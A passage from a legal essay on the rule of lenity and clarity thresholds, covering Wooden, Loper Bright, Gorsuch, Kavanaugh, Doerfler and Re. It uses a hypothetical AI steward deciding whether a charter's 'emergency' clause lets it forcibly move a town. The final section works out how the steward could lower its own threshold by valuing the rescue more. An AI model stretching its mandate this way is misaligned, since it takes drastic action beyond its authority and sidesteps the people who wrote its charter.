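2. A court that uses every tool will almost always reach a conclusion about the best reading.
3. Therefore lenity "rarely if ever comes into play".

The first premise has support in the Court's precedents, though judges dispute the word "grievous". For the second, Kavanaugh quoted two opinions from *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a case about agency regulations. Kagan wrote that hard interpretive puzzles "can often be solved", and Kavanaugh wrote in a separate opinion that courts will "almost always" arrive at a best interpretation. His claim is stronger than hers but also plausible, because a judge who has to choose between two readings can usually say which one seems better.

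The conclusion follows from these premises only if a statute with a best reading is never grievously ambiguous, and Kavanaugh did not argue for that. The best reading may beat the others by too small a margin to make the text clear. On the scale he used in 2016, a reading that leads by 55–45 is the best one, but a judge with a 65–35 rule, as he described himself, would call the statute ambiguous. Under the *Wooden* argument, the defendant would go to prison if that 55–45 reading favored the government.

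Kavanaugh could reply that a 55–45 statute is ambiguous but not grievously so. That makes the argument valid, but only by defining "grievous" so that lenity applies only when the readings are almost evenly balanced. He defended a demanding test by writing that ambiguity is "in the eye of the beholder", so a looser test would make judges less consistent. But if judges can't reliably identify ambiguity, they can't reliably identify grievous ambiguity either. A test that is rarely met does give them fewer occasions to disagree, but never applying lenity would reduce disagreement even further.

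Judge Neomi Rao, who sits on Kavanaugh's former court, is more open about the gap. In *Best Meaning Interpretation*, Rao (2025) holds that hard cases have correct answers, as the philosopher Ronald Dworkin did on very different grounds. But she grants that a text with a best meaning may have other plausible meanings. She quotes the legal scholar Gary Lawson's observation that indeterminacy nearly vanishes when a judge looks only for the best attainable answer, "even if the level of uncertainty is very high". A judge can therefore have an answer in every case and still be quite unsure of many of them, and lenity was meant for those uncertain cases.

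### How the Court ended *Chevron*'s trigger

The Court has already removed one major ambiguity trigger, the one in *Chevron*. In that case, the Environmental Protection Agency had allowed states to treat all the polluting equipment in one industrial grouping as a single "stationary source" under the Clean Air Act. In 1984 the six participating justices decided that Congress had not addressed whether the term could be read this way, and they accepted the agency's reading. The Court later justified this deference by presuming that when Congress leaves an ambiguity in a statute that an agency will administer, it wants the agency to resolve it.

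Kavanaugh, who had worked in the White House for more than five years, thought *Chevron* made officials bolder. In a passage Blackman quotes, he describes them reasoning that a court will probably uphold the agency if it finds the statute ambiguous, and "isn't just about every statute ambiguous in some fashion or another?" Kethledge recalled that when he was on the bench, government lawyers sometimes answered hard questions by telling him that the court owed the agency deference. He also thought deference tempted judges to stop too soon, like a grouse hunter who takes a cleared path instead of pushing through the alder bushes. *Chevron* could thus encourage judges to manufacture ambiguity when they liked the agency's reading and clarity when they didn't.

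It is hard to say how often finding a statute ambiguous changed the result. The Federal Tax Procedure Blog (2026) covers two large sets of appeals court decisions that scholars had classed as applications of *Chevron*, and reports finding no case in which a court said it was upholding an agency's reading even though another was better. Kavanaugh, however, recalled taking part in cases where the judges agreed that the agency's reading was not the best but still disagreed about the outcome. Both accounts may be accurate, since a court that intends to defer need not say which reading it would have preferred. In one of the two fishing cases that led to *Loper Bright*, the appeals court upheld the agency's rule and declined to say whether the statute was clear or the court was deferring.

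The Court first made ambiguity harder to find. In *Kisor*, it kept a related doctrine, under which judges defer to an agency's reading of its own regulations, but told judges to exhaust the ordinary tools of construction before calling a regulation ambiguous. That instruction has the same structure as the first premise in *Wooden*. A judge who follows it will find fewer ambiguities, even if the definition of ambiguity stays the same.

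In *Loper Bright* the U.S. Supreme Court stopped treating a statute's ambiguity as a reason to defer to an agency's reading. Roberts wrote that statutes have a single best meaning "no matter how impenetrable" they are, and that a reading which is not the best "is not permissible". Judges may still learn from an agency's experience. If the best reading of a statute gives the agency a choice, for instance by telling it to set "reasonable" limits, judges must respect that. Kavanaugh had proposed nearly the same exception in 2016.

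It is disputed whether this reasoning also condemns lenity. Gluck (2024), in *Overruling Chevron Without a Coherent Theory of Statutory Interpretation*, points out that ambiguity triggers most of the Court's interpretive doctrines, so the end of *Chevron* leaves the general problem unsolved. Roberts also wrote that presumptions have a place only "to the extent that they approximate reality". Lenity does not meet that standard well. When Gluck and Lisa Bressman surveyed the staff who draft bills in Congress, fewer than 15% used lenity or the assumptions behind it, whereas *Chevron* was one of the few interpretive rules they knew. Gluck doubts that the Court meant to discard lenity and the many other rules that would fail its tests.

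Gluck's criticism is effective against the opinion's broader statements. But the decision rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how courts review agencies and has no bearing on how they read criminal laws. And lenity's defenders rely mainly on fair warning and the separation of powers, neither of which depends on how many congressional staff know the rule.

### What a defendant loses

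Under *Chevron*, an agency won more easily once a judge found its statute ambiguous. Dropping that ambiguity test gives someone challenging an agency a judge who decides the question independently. Under lenity, however, a finding of ambiguity helps the person whom the government wants to punish, so dropping the test takes a defence away from people whose reading is reasonable but second-best.

Suppose a judge hears a hundred criminal cases, and in each one the government's reading has a 55 percent chance of being right and the defendant's has a 45 percent chance. If the judge always adopts the best reading, about 45 people will be punished under a wrong one. If the judge applies lenity in every case, about 55 decisions will be wrong, but each mistake will favour the defendant. A judge who applies lenity therefore accepts more mistakes overall in order to avoid the kind that puts people in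 prison without legal authority.

Someone who thinks the two kinds of mistake are equally bad should side with Kavanaugh. Criminal courts do not treat them as equal when they decide facts, since a jury that thinks the defendant is 55% likely to be guilty must acquit. Kavanaugh is right that nobody can measure 55%, but juries cannot measure reasonable doubt either. He would need to explain why an imprecise standard is tolerable for facts but not for law. He could answer that a ruling on law binds later cases, so inconsistency does more damage. That is a reason to settle each statute's meaning once, though a court can do that in the defendant's favour as easily as in the government's.

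The loss is limited, because the best reading often favours the defendant. It did for Zabawa and Wooden, and in Johnson's count most defendants won without lenity. Rao adds *Fischer v. United States* (2024), in which the Court read an obstruction law narrowly, so prosecutors could no longer use it as they had against people who entered the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Rao thinks the words seemed plainly to favour the government until they were read with the rest of the statute. The people who lose out are those like Pulsifer, who have a respectable reading that most of the judges find slightly or somewhat worse.

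The change would be larger for the AI steward above the dam. The steward could put the odds that "emergency" covers the dam at 55–45, admit that the other reading is reasonable, and still move the town. The charter's restraint rule would have no effect in any dispute where the steward could rank the readings.

### Whether a guilty-mind rule can do lenity's work

Kavanaugh agrees with Gorsuch that people deserve fair notice of what is criminal. In his *Wooden* concurrence he argued that other rules protect fair notice better, above all the presumption of *mens rea* (a guilty mind), which requires the government to prove a culpable mental state for each element of a federal crime unless Congress "plainly provides otherwise". He also suggested that when a defendant did not know of a prohibition and could not reasonably have anticipated it, courts might require proof that the defendant knew the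 conduct was unlawful, or allow ignorance of the law as a defence.

This would protect some people better than lenity does. Lenity does not help a shopkeeper who breaks an obscure but clear regulation, because the text is not ambiguous, but a rule that requires knowledge could lead to an acquittal. The presumption also seems to affect results, since the Supreme Court relied on it in a few of the narrow decisions that Johnson studied and did not rely on lenity in any of them.

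But the presumption would not have helped Wooden. He knew he was burgling storage units, and the dispute seventeen years later was about how to count the burglaries. Pulsifer knew about his own convictions, and Muscarello knew he had a gun in his glove compartment. In each case the question was the scope of a penalty, which no finding about the defendant's state of mind would have settled. The presumption also does little to protect the separation of powers, lenity's other purpose.

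The presumption also brings back the question that Kavanaugh wanted to avoid, because a judge applying it must decide whether Congress "plainly" dispensed with a guilty mind, and "plainly" is no easier to measure than "clearly". The same is true of the other plain-statement rules that he would keep for his second step. The Oxford Political Review's *Language and the Law* (2024) raises a similar objection: if the most accurate reading of a statute means harsher punishment, a court still has to know how plausible a milder reading must be before it may choose it. Kavanaugh therefore keeps some clarity thresholds and removes others. Under the ones he keeps, the government loses unless it can point to plain words, whereas under lenity as he describes it, the defendant has to show that every other tool has failed.

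A charter's drafters could borrow that arrangement. They could forbid the steward to remove anyone from home unless the charter expressly names the danger, instead of telling it to prefer the less drastic reading of unclear text. The steward would still have to interpret "expressly", but it would find it much harder to argue that the word "emergency" expressly names a dam that may stand for another nine years.

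## The view that any reasonable doubt should trigger restraint

Other judges want to keep lenity's trigger but make it much easier to satisfy. They would rule for the defendant whenever a reasonable doubt about the statute's meaning remains, even if they think the government has the better reading. Justice Neil Gorsuch, the main advocate of this view on the present Supreme Court, traces it to Chief Justice John Marshall.

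### A killing on a river in China

In *United States v. Wiltberger* (1820), the Supreme Court considered the case of an American merchant ship's master who had killed one of his seamen while the ship lay thirty-five miles up a river in China. A jury found him guilty of manslaughter, but the trial judges disagreed about whether an American court could hear the case. A 1790 statute punished murder on the high seas "or in any river, haven, basin or bay". Four sections later, it punished manslaughter "upon the high seas" without mentioning rivers. The Attorney General argued that Congress must have wanted to punish both crimes in the same places, so the Court should apply the murder section's list of waters to manslaughter.

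Shadgett (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Lenity*, calls the missing words an apparent oversight and notes that Marshall himself thought it "extremely improbable" that Congress had meant to distinguish the two crimes. Marshall ruled for the ship's master anyway, because a river half a mile wide is not the high seas in ordinary speech and because he thought it dangerous for a court to punish an act merely for being as bad as those the statute lists. He based the strict reading of penal laws on "the tenderness of the law for the rights of individuals" and on the principle that the legislature, not a court, defines crimes.

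Marshall also said that courts must not read penal laws "so strictly as to defeat the obvious intention of the legislature", a line the Court repeated in 1943 when it was weakening the rule. In *Wiltberger*, he thought the words "high seas" plainly excluded a river, so he did not weigh two reasonable meanings. He refused to let evidence of what Congress wanted override the words. The case is therefore good authority against stretching a statute to fit its purpose, but weaker authority for a reasonable-doubt test, under which a defendant should win when the words themselves have two plausible meanings.

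Later cases support that claim more directly. In 1850 the Court wrote that "all reasonable doubts" about the meaning of a penal statute should favour the defendant, and Gorsuch collects several similar statements from nineteenth-century cases and treatises. One of them fits his view less well. In 1812 Marshall said the rule applied when "the mind balances and hesitates" between two constructions, which sounds closer to a tie than to a reasonable doubt.

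In the late twentieth century, Justice Antonin Scalia took up the reasonable-doubt test, asking whether a reasonable doubt remained after using all the legitimate tools of interpretation. He objected when colleagues used legislative history to settle such a doubt against a defendant. Harawa quotes his demand that the Court either honour the rule of lenity or openly reduce it to "a historical curiosity".

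### Gorsuch's argument in *Wooden*

When the Supreme Court held that Wooden had burgled ten storage units on one occasion, Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, told judges to consider the timing and location of the crimes and how closely they were related. Gorsuch agreed with the result but thought these factors did not settle the case. Each unit had its own number and held a different person's property. Nobody had established whether the break-ins took one hour or several, and Wooden could have gone home after any of them. Gorsuch also questioned whether people would say that a burglar who tore through the walls between adjoining townhouses had burgled them all at the same location. He concluded that Wooden should win because reasonable people could disagree about whether the burglaries happened on one occasion.

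Gorsuch defended lenity on the same two grounds as its other defenders, fair notice and the separation of powers, but he developed both. He granted that hardly anyone reads statutes, but replied that fair notice protects people whether they read the law or not, because they should suffer penalties "only for violating standing rules announced in advance". On the separation of powers, he argued that a new federal crime needs the assent of the people's representatives, and that a judge who extends a doubtful statute bypasses them. Because a judge may do this unintentionally, Gorsuch wanted a rule rather than just an appeal to judges' good faith.

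Gorsuch was scathing about the requirement that ambiguity be "grievous". If a sheriff seized your home under a loosely written statute, would you be satisfied to hear from a judge that the statute is ambiguous but the sheriff wins because the ambiguity isn't grievous? Gorsuch also attacked the requirement's history. The 1974 remark about grievous ambiguity was unnecessary to the decision, since the Court had found no ambiguity. The phrase about first seizing "everything from which aid can be derived", which supporters of the requirement also cite, comes from an 1805 opinion in which Marshall was discussing whether a court could consult a statute's title.

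The historical argument is strong, and Gorsuch noted that Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who defended the requirement in the same case, had not answered it. The sheriff example is weaker because it doesn't say which reading the judge thinks is better. Kavanaugh could reply that the statute, on its best reading, does authorise the seizure, and that the homeowner is complaining about untidy drafting. Gorsuch and Kavanaugh therefore disagree about whether the government may punish someone under a law that only probably covers the conduct. Gorsuch made his best point on this in a footnote, where he wondered how a judge could impose a punishment without being sure beyond a reasonable doubt that the law applied to the facts, when a jury must be that sure of the facts themselves.

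Gorsuch would also have judges apply lenity as soon as the traditional tools leave the text unclear, without turning to legislative history or to a purpose the statute does not express. This may matter as much as the threshold because, as *Reconstructing the Rule of Lenity* points out, lenity has no role once a court decides that such material has resolved the ambiguity. Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined these parts of the opinion, but not the part about Wooden's own burglaries.

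### What the interpreter has to deny

A judge who requires grievous ambiguity can call the defendant's reading reasonable and still rule for the government. Under Gorsuch's test, a judge who finds that reading reasonable after using the proper tools of interpretation must rule for the defendant, so the judge can rule for the government only by writing that the reading is unreasonable.

Saying that the opposing reading is unreasonable is a much stronger claim than saying that the government's reading is better, and critics can attack it more easily. They can point to a capable judge who adopted the opposing reading and ask what mistake that judge made. To dispute which reading is better, they would have to weigh all the evidence again, and might end up with only a different opinion.

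Similarly, the AI steward above the dam could no longer move the town just because it had somewhat better arguments that "emergency" covers a dam likely to fail within ten years. It would have to claim that a resident who thinks an emergency is something sudden is misreading the word. Most residents could judge that claim without checking the steward's four hundred pages.

But the lower threshold also gives an interpreter more reason to exaggerate a text's clarity. Justice Stephen Breyer could concede some ambiguity in *Muscarello* without freeing the defendant. A judge who wants the same result under Gorsuch's test has to deny the ambiguity, so the test could produce more exaggerated claims of clarity, though they would be easier to expose. Existing counts of lenity cases do not show which effect would be larger.

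Shadgett would abolish the separate finding of ambiguity. Judges would read a criminal statute with lenity in mind from the start, and would rather err by reading it too narrowly than too broadly. They could then no longer avoid lenity by declaring the text clear. But they would also never have to commit to a statement like "the defendant's reading is unreasonable", which outsiders could have tested.

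### Where the Supreme Court stands

The Supreme Court has not chosen between the tests. Harawa quotes the full Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in New Orleans, which observed that the Court "does not appear to have decided which of these standards governs". Judges also disagree about whether lenity binds them. *The Future of Criminal Statutory Interpretation* (Hamilton, 2025) cites a survey in which thirteen of forty-two federal appellate judges considered it a mandatory rule.

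In *Snyder* (2024) six justices held that a federal law against bribing state and local officials does not cover gratuities for things they have already done, as SCOTUSblog's *Snyder v. United States* reports. Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, objected that the government's reading would leave officials to guess which gifts they could accept, with up to ten years in prison if they guessed wrong. That is a fair-notice argument, and Gorsuch wrote separately that lenity "is what's at work behind today's decision". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor and Kagan, called the narrow reading "absurd and atextual", as National Review quotes. Yet Sotomayor had endorsed Gorsuch's test in *Wooden*, and both she and Jackson joined his dissent in *Pulsifer*. Evidently, judges who agree that any reasonable doubt should favour the defendant can still disagree about whether a text leaves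 any.

*Hewitt v. United States* (2025) was closer. Until 2018, a defendant convicted of several gun offences in a single prosecution could face a 25-year minimum for each additional count. The First Step Act cut this to five years, including for older offences "if a sentence for the offense has not been imposed" by the date of the Act. Some defendants had been sentenced before that date, but a court had later thrown out the sentence. The Court held, by five votes to four, that they should get the shorter minimum. Jackson's majority opinion relied partly on the verb tense, arguing that an Olympic athlete says she "has been awarded" a medal only if she still has it. Justice Samuel Alito replied in dissent that throwing out a sentence does not change the historical fact that a judge imposed it.

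Alito conceded that the grammar "conceivably leaves some room for either reading". Under Gorsuch's test he would have had to show that the rest of the statute made the defendants' reading unreasonable, which would have been difficult because the government itself supported that reading. Five justices thought the ordinary tools of interpretation favoured the defendants, so they did not need lenity. Hamilton thinks the statute was grievously ambiguous and finds it somewhat surprising that the majority did not invoke the rule.

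The Supreme Court made the strongest recent demand for clarity in *Barrett v. United States* (2026). Dwayne Barrett took part in a robbery in which his accomplice shot and killed a man. One subsection of a federal statute punishes using a gun in a violent crime, and another punishes causing a death while doing so. An appeals court told the trial judge to enter a conviction under each. All nine justices disagreed. The government did too, so the Court appointed a lawyer to defend the appeals court's ruling.

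Jackson's opinion relied on a presumption from *Blockburger v. United States* (1932), which the Court applied without changing it, as Cooke points out in *Court unanimously holds that double jeopardy bars convictions for two firearm offenses*. A court asks whether each offence requires proof of a fact that the other does not. If not, they are the same offence, and the court presumes that Congress authorised only one conviction. It allows two only if the tools of construction "leave us certain" that Congress wanted them. Congress had written "in addition to the punishment provided for" elsewhere in the same section when it wanted convictions to accumulate, but it wrote nothing similar here.

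This presumption is more demanding than lenity, and a judge doesn't have to find the text unclear before applying it. It applies when two lists of elements overlap, which is far easier to check than ambiguity, and everyone involved in the case agreed that the offences overlapped. A charter could do the same by tying restraint to something observable, such as whether an action would force people to leave their homes. But the unanimous vote is weak evidence that requiring a high degree of clarity makes judges agree, because the wording already pointed strongly towards one conviction.

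Johnson (2025), in *Major-Questions Lenity*, proposes another trigger, the size of the power the government claims. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of vast economic and political significance. Johnson argues that lenity has the same basis in the separation of powers, and that the Court has begun to reason similarly about crimes. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), it worried that the government's reading of an identity-theft law would cover a lawyer who inflates her hours and a waiter who substitutes a cheaper steak. The proposal fits decisions the Court has made. It would help someone like Wooden less, because his case depended on how to count a night's burglaries, and lawyers would presumably argue about "major" as they now argue about "ambiguous".

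### Objections to a low threshold

The votes in *Snyder* support Kavanaugh's worry that a looser trigger would make judges less consistent. "Reasonable" and "grievous" are both vague, but if many statutes have a fairly good second reading and few have two readings that are almost equal, a reasonable-doubt test will produce more borderline cases than a test that requires a near tie. Lenity's defenders have to accept some inconsistency in exchange for fewer mistakes against defendants.

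Many judges also fear that a good lawyer can find a doubt in anything. Gorsuch thought some cases were easy even under the vague word "occasions". One gunshot that hits two people is one occasion, and two murders separated by years and miles are two, even if a lawyer argues otherwise. Prosecutors make ingenious arguments too, as the Attorney General did when he tried to move words from one section of the 1790 statute to another. The Fifth Circuit has shown one way to limit the effect of wrongly finding a text clear. In a challenge to a federal regulation, it held that a bump stock, a device that lets a rifle fire rapidly, was not a "machinegun". It added that even if it was wrong, lenity would require it to read the statute against criminal liability. A court that rules against a defendant can't use lenity to support its result in this way.

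A deeper objection is that restraint favours some people over others. In *When Canons Can Corrupt*, McGarity makes this case against clear-statement rules in administrative law. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), a couple had begun filling in land near an Idaho lake to build a house, and the Environmental Protection Agency told them the land was protected wetland. The Supreme Court ruled for the couple and said that Congress must use "exceedingly clear language" to significantly alter the government's power over private property. McGarity grants that such rules keep important decisions with elected legislators. But he argues that they have no basis in the Constitution's text, that judges can easily manipulate them, and that they remove protection from people who depend on environmental and safety laws.

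Lenity is not neutral either. Its defenders should admit this, but they can reply that the person it protects faces prison, and that it has a stronger constitutional basis than a presumption in favour of landowners. Shadgett recounts Amy Coney Barrett's argument, made before she became a judge, that a rule that tilts interpretation is legitimate only if it protects a constitutional value, and is tolerable because Congress can override the results. This is a good reason to treat lenity differently from the rule in *Sackett*, but lenity can still harm other people. In *Wiltberger*, the prosecution told the Court that China left such cases to the offender's own country. If that was right, Marshall's decision meant that nobody would punish the killing. Gorsuch accepts that some cases will "fall through the gaps" until the legislature acts.

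McGarity thinks there is a "vanishingly small likelihood" that Congress will act after a court rejects an agency's claim to power. If so, Congress's power to override such decisions is of little use. Congress has a somewhat better record in criminal law. After the Supreme Court read "uses" narrowly in a 1995 gun case, Congress added possession of a gun to the statute, as the Court recalls in *Barrett*. One amendment from the 1990s does not show that Congress would respond as readily now. Still, prosecutors are better placed to ask Congress for a broader law than prisoners are to ask for a narrower one, so an error in the defendant's favour is probably easier to correct. The drafters of a charter could make correction easier still by naming people who can grant the steward a specific power within days of its request.

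## The view that clear means clear enough for the rule's purpose

Kavanaugh would drop most clarity thresholds because nobody can say how clear a text must be, and Gorsuch would fix lenity's threshold at reasonable doubt. Ryan Doerfler, a law professor at Harvard, thinks that different rules need different thresholds. In *How Clear is "Clear"?* (2023) he argues that calling a text clear means calling it "clear enough for present purposes". Doerfler had earlier compared "clear" with "tall", which is meaningful even though a woman can be tall for a gymnast without being tall for a basketball player. A statute might likewise be clear enough to support a parking fine but not a prison sentence. On this view, judges who disagree about how clear a criminal statute must be are usually disagreeing about what lenity is for, which is an ordinary legal dispute.

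### Evidence rules and decision rules

An evidence rule, in Doerfler's terms, governs which materials a court consults and in what order. For example, courts often say they will look at legislative history only if a statute's words are ambiguous. A decision rule governs what a court does when it has looked at everything and still isn't sure what the statute means. *Going “Clear”* (Doerfler 2019), an earlier version of the article, used the clumsier but more descriptive names "evidence-management" and "uncertainty-management" doctrines.

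An evidence rule is good if it helps judges find out what a statute means. Doerfler thinks such rules usually get in the way, because a person who wants the truth seldom has reason to ignore one kind of evidence until another kind has failed. Justice John Paul Stevens once asked why judges should confine themselves to the text if other tools "provide better evidence". There may be exceptions, such as evidence that takes a lot of effort to gather or tends to mislead.

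A decision rule depends on the practical claim that one kind of mistake is worse than the other, so a court that is unsure should risk the less harmful one. Assessing the rule requires asking whether the supposedly safer mistake does less harm, and how much less.

Lenity is a decision rule, not evidence of what a statute means. If a judge has considered the evidence and still can't tell whether a man who trades a gun for cocaine "uses" it, lenity requires a ruling for the man, on the ground that punishing someone without authority is worse than failing to punish someone Congress meant to reach. Doerfler concludes that courts should almost always finish with the evidence before they ask whether a text is clear enough to make a decision rule unnecessary. He applies the same reasoning to agencies. Under the *Skidmore* doctrine, a judge gives an agency's reading whatever weight its reasoning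 deserves. The agency's reading is therefore evidence, and a judge should have considered it before deciding whether a statute was ambiguous enough for *Chevron* deference.

This supports Frankfurter and Kavanaugh in putting lenity last, but not Kavanaugh's conclusion that lenity should hardly ever apply. A court could consider lenity last, as a jury considers reasonable doubt last, and still rule for the government only if the government's reading was much stronger than the defendant's.

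### Clear to whom?

Doerfler deals only with the clarity of statutory text. Richard Re, whose reading of *Yates* Doerfler disputed, had written about the clarity of law in general in "Clarity Doctrines" (2019). Re also thinks that a rule's purpose should determine how much clarity it requires. He argues that declaring a text clear is an action with winners and losers, which a court must justify like any other action. But he adds that a court must know whose view of the text matters.

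The kind of clarity that matters is sometimes certainty, the deciding court's own confidence that it has the right answer, and sometimes predictability, the likelihood that other interpreters would reach the same answer. An expert may solve a mathematical puzzle in seconds and be certain of the solution, although most people would struggle and disagree about the answer. People can also agree without being right. If a garbled phone message leaves several friends unsure where to meet, they may all go to the clock at Grand Central Station, even if the caller named somewhere else.

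Re illustrates the difference with two Supreme Court cases about police questioning. The police must give certain warnings to a suspect in custody, and both cases asked whether a suspect's age affects whether he is in custody. In *Yarborough v. Alvarado* (2004), the Court was reviewing a state court's decision under a statute that let it intervene only if the state court had unreasonably applied "clearly established" law. It held five to four that its precedents had not clearly answered the question. In *J.D.B. v. North Carolina* (2011), where no such statute applied, it confidently held, again five to four, that age does matter. Justice Anthony Kennedy was in the majority both times. His votes are consistent if clarity under the statute depended on what a competent state court could have predicted from earlier decisions, not on how sure the justices were.

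Certainty is a sensible test of clarity when accuracy is the main aim and the deciding court is good at finding the answer, while predictability makes sense when a rule protects people who had to guess what the law was before a court told them. But judges who look for certainty tend to think that their own views are clearly right, so they end up asking which reading is better instead of whether the text is clear. Judges who look for predictability tend to keep raising the standard until only an earlier case on nearly the same facts can meet it.

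The purpose of lenity could be to stop courts from punishing people without authority from Congress, in which case the judge's certainty matters. It could also be to give fair warning, in which case it matters whether a potential defendant could have predicted the ruling. This second purpose complicates Doerfler's order of steps, because a court could use every tool to decide what a statute means, but then set aside the tools that ordinary readers don't have, such as the canon against surplusage, when it decides whether the statute was clear.

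Re concludes from this that if lenity and constitutional avoidance are both about predictability, the Supreme Court should swap its tests for them. The Court requires "grievous" ambiguity before it applies lenity, but it applies avoidance to statutes that it could easily have called clear. Congress has plenty of lawyers to warn it that a statute may be unconstitutional, while most people who face criminal charges have never had legal advice about the statute they are accused of breaking. The same reasoning would give business defendants less help from lenity than ordinary defendants, whereas Corriston suspects courts of doing the reverse.

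In the dam example, the steward might be 95% sure that "emergency" covers the dam, while the town's residents are evenly divided. A charter that relied on the steward's certainty would probably let the steward move the town, but one that relied on predictability would not.

### Deriving the threshold

The idea that a threshold should reflect the cost of mistakes can be turned into a short calculation. Suppose an interpreter must either act on a reading, for example by moving a town, or hold back. Let p be the probability that the reading is right. Compared with holding back, acting on a right reading gains B, and acting on a wrong one loses L. The average result of acting is then

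p × B − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero only if

p > L / (L + B).

If L and B are equal, the threshold is 0.5 and the interpreter should follow the best reading, however small its lead. Doerfler describes a bomb squad that knows a bomb is in one of two buildings and has time to secure only one. Neither building is the safer choice, so the squad should go to the likelier one, even if it is far from sure. Kavanaugh's approach in effect assumes that L and B are equal for most statutes.

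In the dam case, suppose the charter's drafters think the harm of moving the town without authority is nine times the good of moving it with authority. Then L = 9 and B = 1, so the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. A steward that thinks its reading has a 0.8 probability of being correct should hold back, because acting would on average lose 1 (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1). At 0.95, acting would on average gain 0.5.

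The formula covers only two choices, but the steward can also ask the people who wrote the charter, since ten years is long enough to do that. At p = 0.92 the steward passes the threshold, but moving the town at once gains only 0.2 on average. If it asks first and gets a reliable answer, it moves the town only when it has the authority, for an average gain of 0.92 minus the loss from the delay. Asking is therefore better unless that loss exceeds 0.72.

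Re distrusts percentages like these because he thinks they give a false sense of precision. A judge who says "80–20" could be tallying the arguments on each side, estimating the odds of keeping the same opinion with perfect information, or guessing how many qualified readers would agree, and these methods can give different numbers. Re's objection is especially serious for vague words like "emergency", since a borderline case may have no correct answer whose probability p could measure. One could instead define p as the chance that whoever has the final say would accept the reading. That makes the number meaningful, but it is useless if the steward has the final say.

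Even rough numbers help us work backwards from a court's threshold to the stakes it implies. Doerfler does this for lenity, without numbers, using *Lockhart v. United States* (2016). A federal statute increased the sentence of anyone with an earlier state conviction connected with "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor or ward". The defendant had abused his adult girlfriend. His earlier conviction counted if the last five words applied only to "abusive sexual conduct", but not if they applied to the whole list.

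Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the majority, applied them only to the last item and called this a "straightforward reading". She relied partly on similar headings in a chapter of federal criminal law, though she conceded she could not be certain Congress had used them as a template. Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that a client who asks an estate agent for "a house, condo, or apartment in New York" would be annoyed to hear about condos in Maryland. Judge Frank Easterbrook, a committed textualist, later remarked that he had no idea who was right.

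Doerfler asks how lenity could fail to apply if Easterbrook couldn't tell. His answer is that courts treat a criminal statute as clear whenever they have any opinion about its best reading. That puts the threshold barely above 0.5, so L and B must be about equal. The courts therefore act as if punishing someone without authority were no worse than letting off someone Congress meant to punish, which few judges would say openly. Doerfler grants that some criminal cases matter less than others, and that a dispute over a five-year or ten-year minimum sentence may not be the most pressing. A judge could also defend the low threshold as a way to make rulings more consistent, as Kavanaugh does, but it is hard to defend as an estimate of the harm that mistakes do.

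### Whether a high threshold gives bias more room

Kavanaugh also worried that judges' preferences affect whether they find a text clear. Doerfler accepts this, but he denies that dropping the threshold would help. He argues that judges can credibly call a very likely reading "clearly" correct, and can just as easily call a somewhat unlikely reading "more likely than not". A higher threshold would then only change the cases in which a judge can overstate how likely a reading is.

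Suppose an interpreter can overstate p by 0.15 before anyone objects. It can then meet a 0.9 threshold with a reading it honestly puts at 0.75, and a 0.5 threshold with one it puts at 0.35. In both cases it can improperly declare the text clear across a band 0.15 wide, as Doerfler's claim predicts. But the number of improper decisions depends on how many disputes fall into each band. If 30 disputes in a hundred lie between 0.75 and 0.9 and 10 lie between 0.35 and 0.5, the high threshold allows three times as many improper decisions as the low one, and if the figures are reversed, the low threshold allows three times as many as the high one.

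The counts of lenity cases by Johnson and others record outcomes, not how likely the judges thought each reading was. There is some reason to expect the bands to contain similar numbers of cases, because parties often settle or plead guilty when they can predict the result. The disputes that reach a judge would then tend to cluster around whatever threshold the law uses. This argument does not apply to the steward, which can choose what to attempt and which clause to rely on, and has no opponent who might settle.

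The amount by which an interpreter can overstate p may also depend on the threshold. To get from 0.35 to 0.5, an interpreter has to present the worse reading as at least equal to the better one. To get from 0.75 to 0.9, it can rank the readings correctly and exaggerate only the lead. If critics are better at comparing two readings than at measuring the gap between them, they will catch the false ranking more often. An interpreter that can overstate p by 0.15 near the top of the scale might then manage only 0.05 near the middle, and Doerfler's claim would be wrong. But exaggeration could also be measured in odds, and going from 0.75 to 0.9 triples the odds, from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1. An interpreter that could triple the odds anywhere could also raise 0.25 to 0.5, so it could overstate p by more at the low threshold.

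Doerfler's conclusion doesn't require the two bands to be equal, however, because the improper decisions are not equally harmful. With L = 9 and B = 1, acting on a reading whose true probability is 0.8 loses 1 on average, and acting on one at 0.45 loses 4.5. Bias lowers a 0.9 threshold to 0.75, which still offers some protection. It lowers a 0.5 threshold to 0.35, which lets the interpreter act on readings that are probably wrong. A defendant who expects a biased judge should therefore usually prefer the high threshold, even if it leaves somewhat more room for bias.

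Judges can also be biased towards restraint, and a high threshold looks worse when they are. Suppose a judge dislikes a statute and can understate p by 0.15. If the threshold is 0.5, the judge can defeat any reading with a true p of up to 0.65. If the threshold is 0.9, the judge can defeat every reading, since even one that is certainly right drops to 0.85. Most statutes are clear in most of their applications, so judges could do this in a great many cases. Each such mistake gives up a gain of only about 1, compared with a loss of 9 for acting without authority, but enough of them would outweigh the benefit of the rule.

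### Who sets the stakes

These calculations all take L and B as given. In practice, judges choose them when they decide what a rule is for, and they don't always choose the same ones. *Reconstructing the Rule of Lenity* criticises the shifting thresholds for lenity. Doerfler's theory would justify those shifts if they matched changes in the stakes of the cases, but the Supreme Court has not explained them that way.

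Re thinks the Court or Congress could set firmer thresholds, but someone would first have to choose an aim. A threshold could minimise the total number of mistakes, guard against calamities, or give extra protection to vulnerable groups. Each aim would lead to a different threshold, and no fact about language settles which aim to choose. The steward would find a calamity either way, because a flood could kill people and thousands would lose their homes in a forced removal.

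The steward can also lower its own threshold by valuing the rescue more. Moving the town protects people from the flood whether or not the word "emergency" covers the dam. Suppose the steward values the rescue at V and puts the harm of exceeding its authority at 10. It gains V if its reading of the charter is right, and still gains V but loses 10 if its reading is wrong. So B = V and L = 10 − V, which makes the threshold (10 − V) / 10. With V = 1 this gives the earlier figures, L = 9 and a threshold of 0.9. With V = 4 the threshold is 0.6, and with V = 10 it is zero, so the steward would move the town if there were any chance that the charter allowed it.

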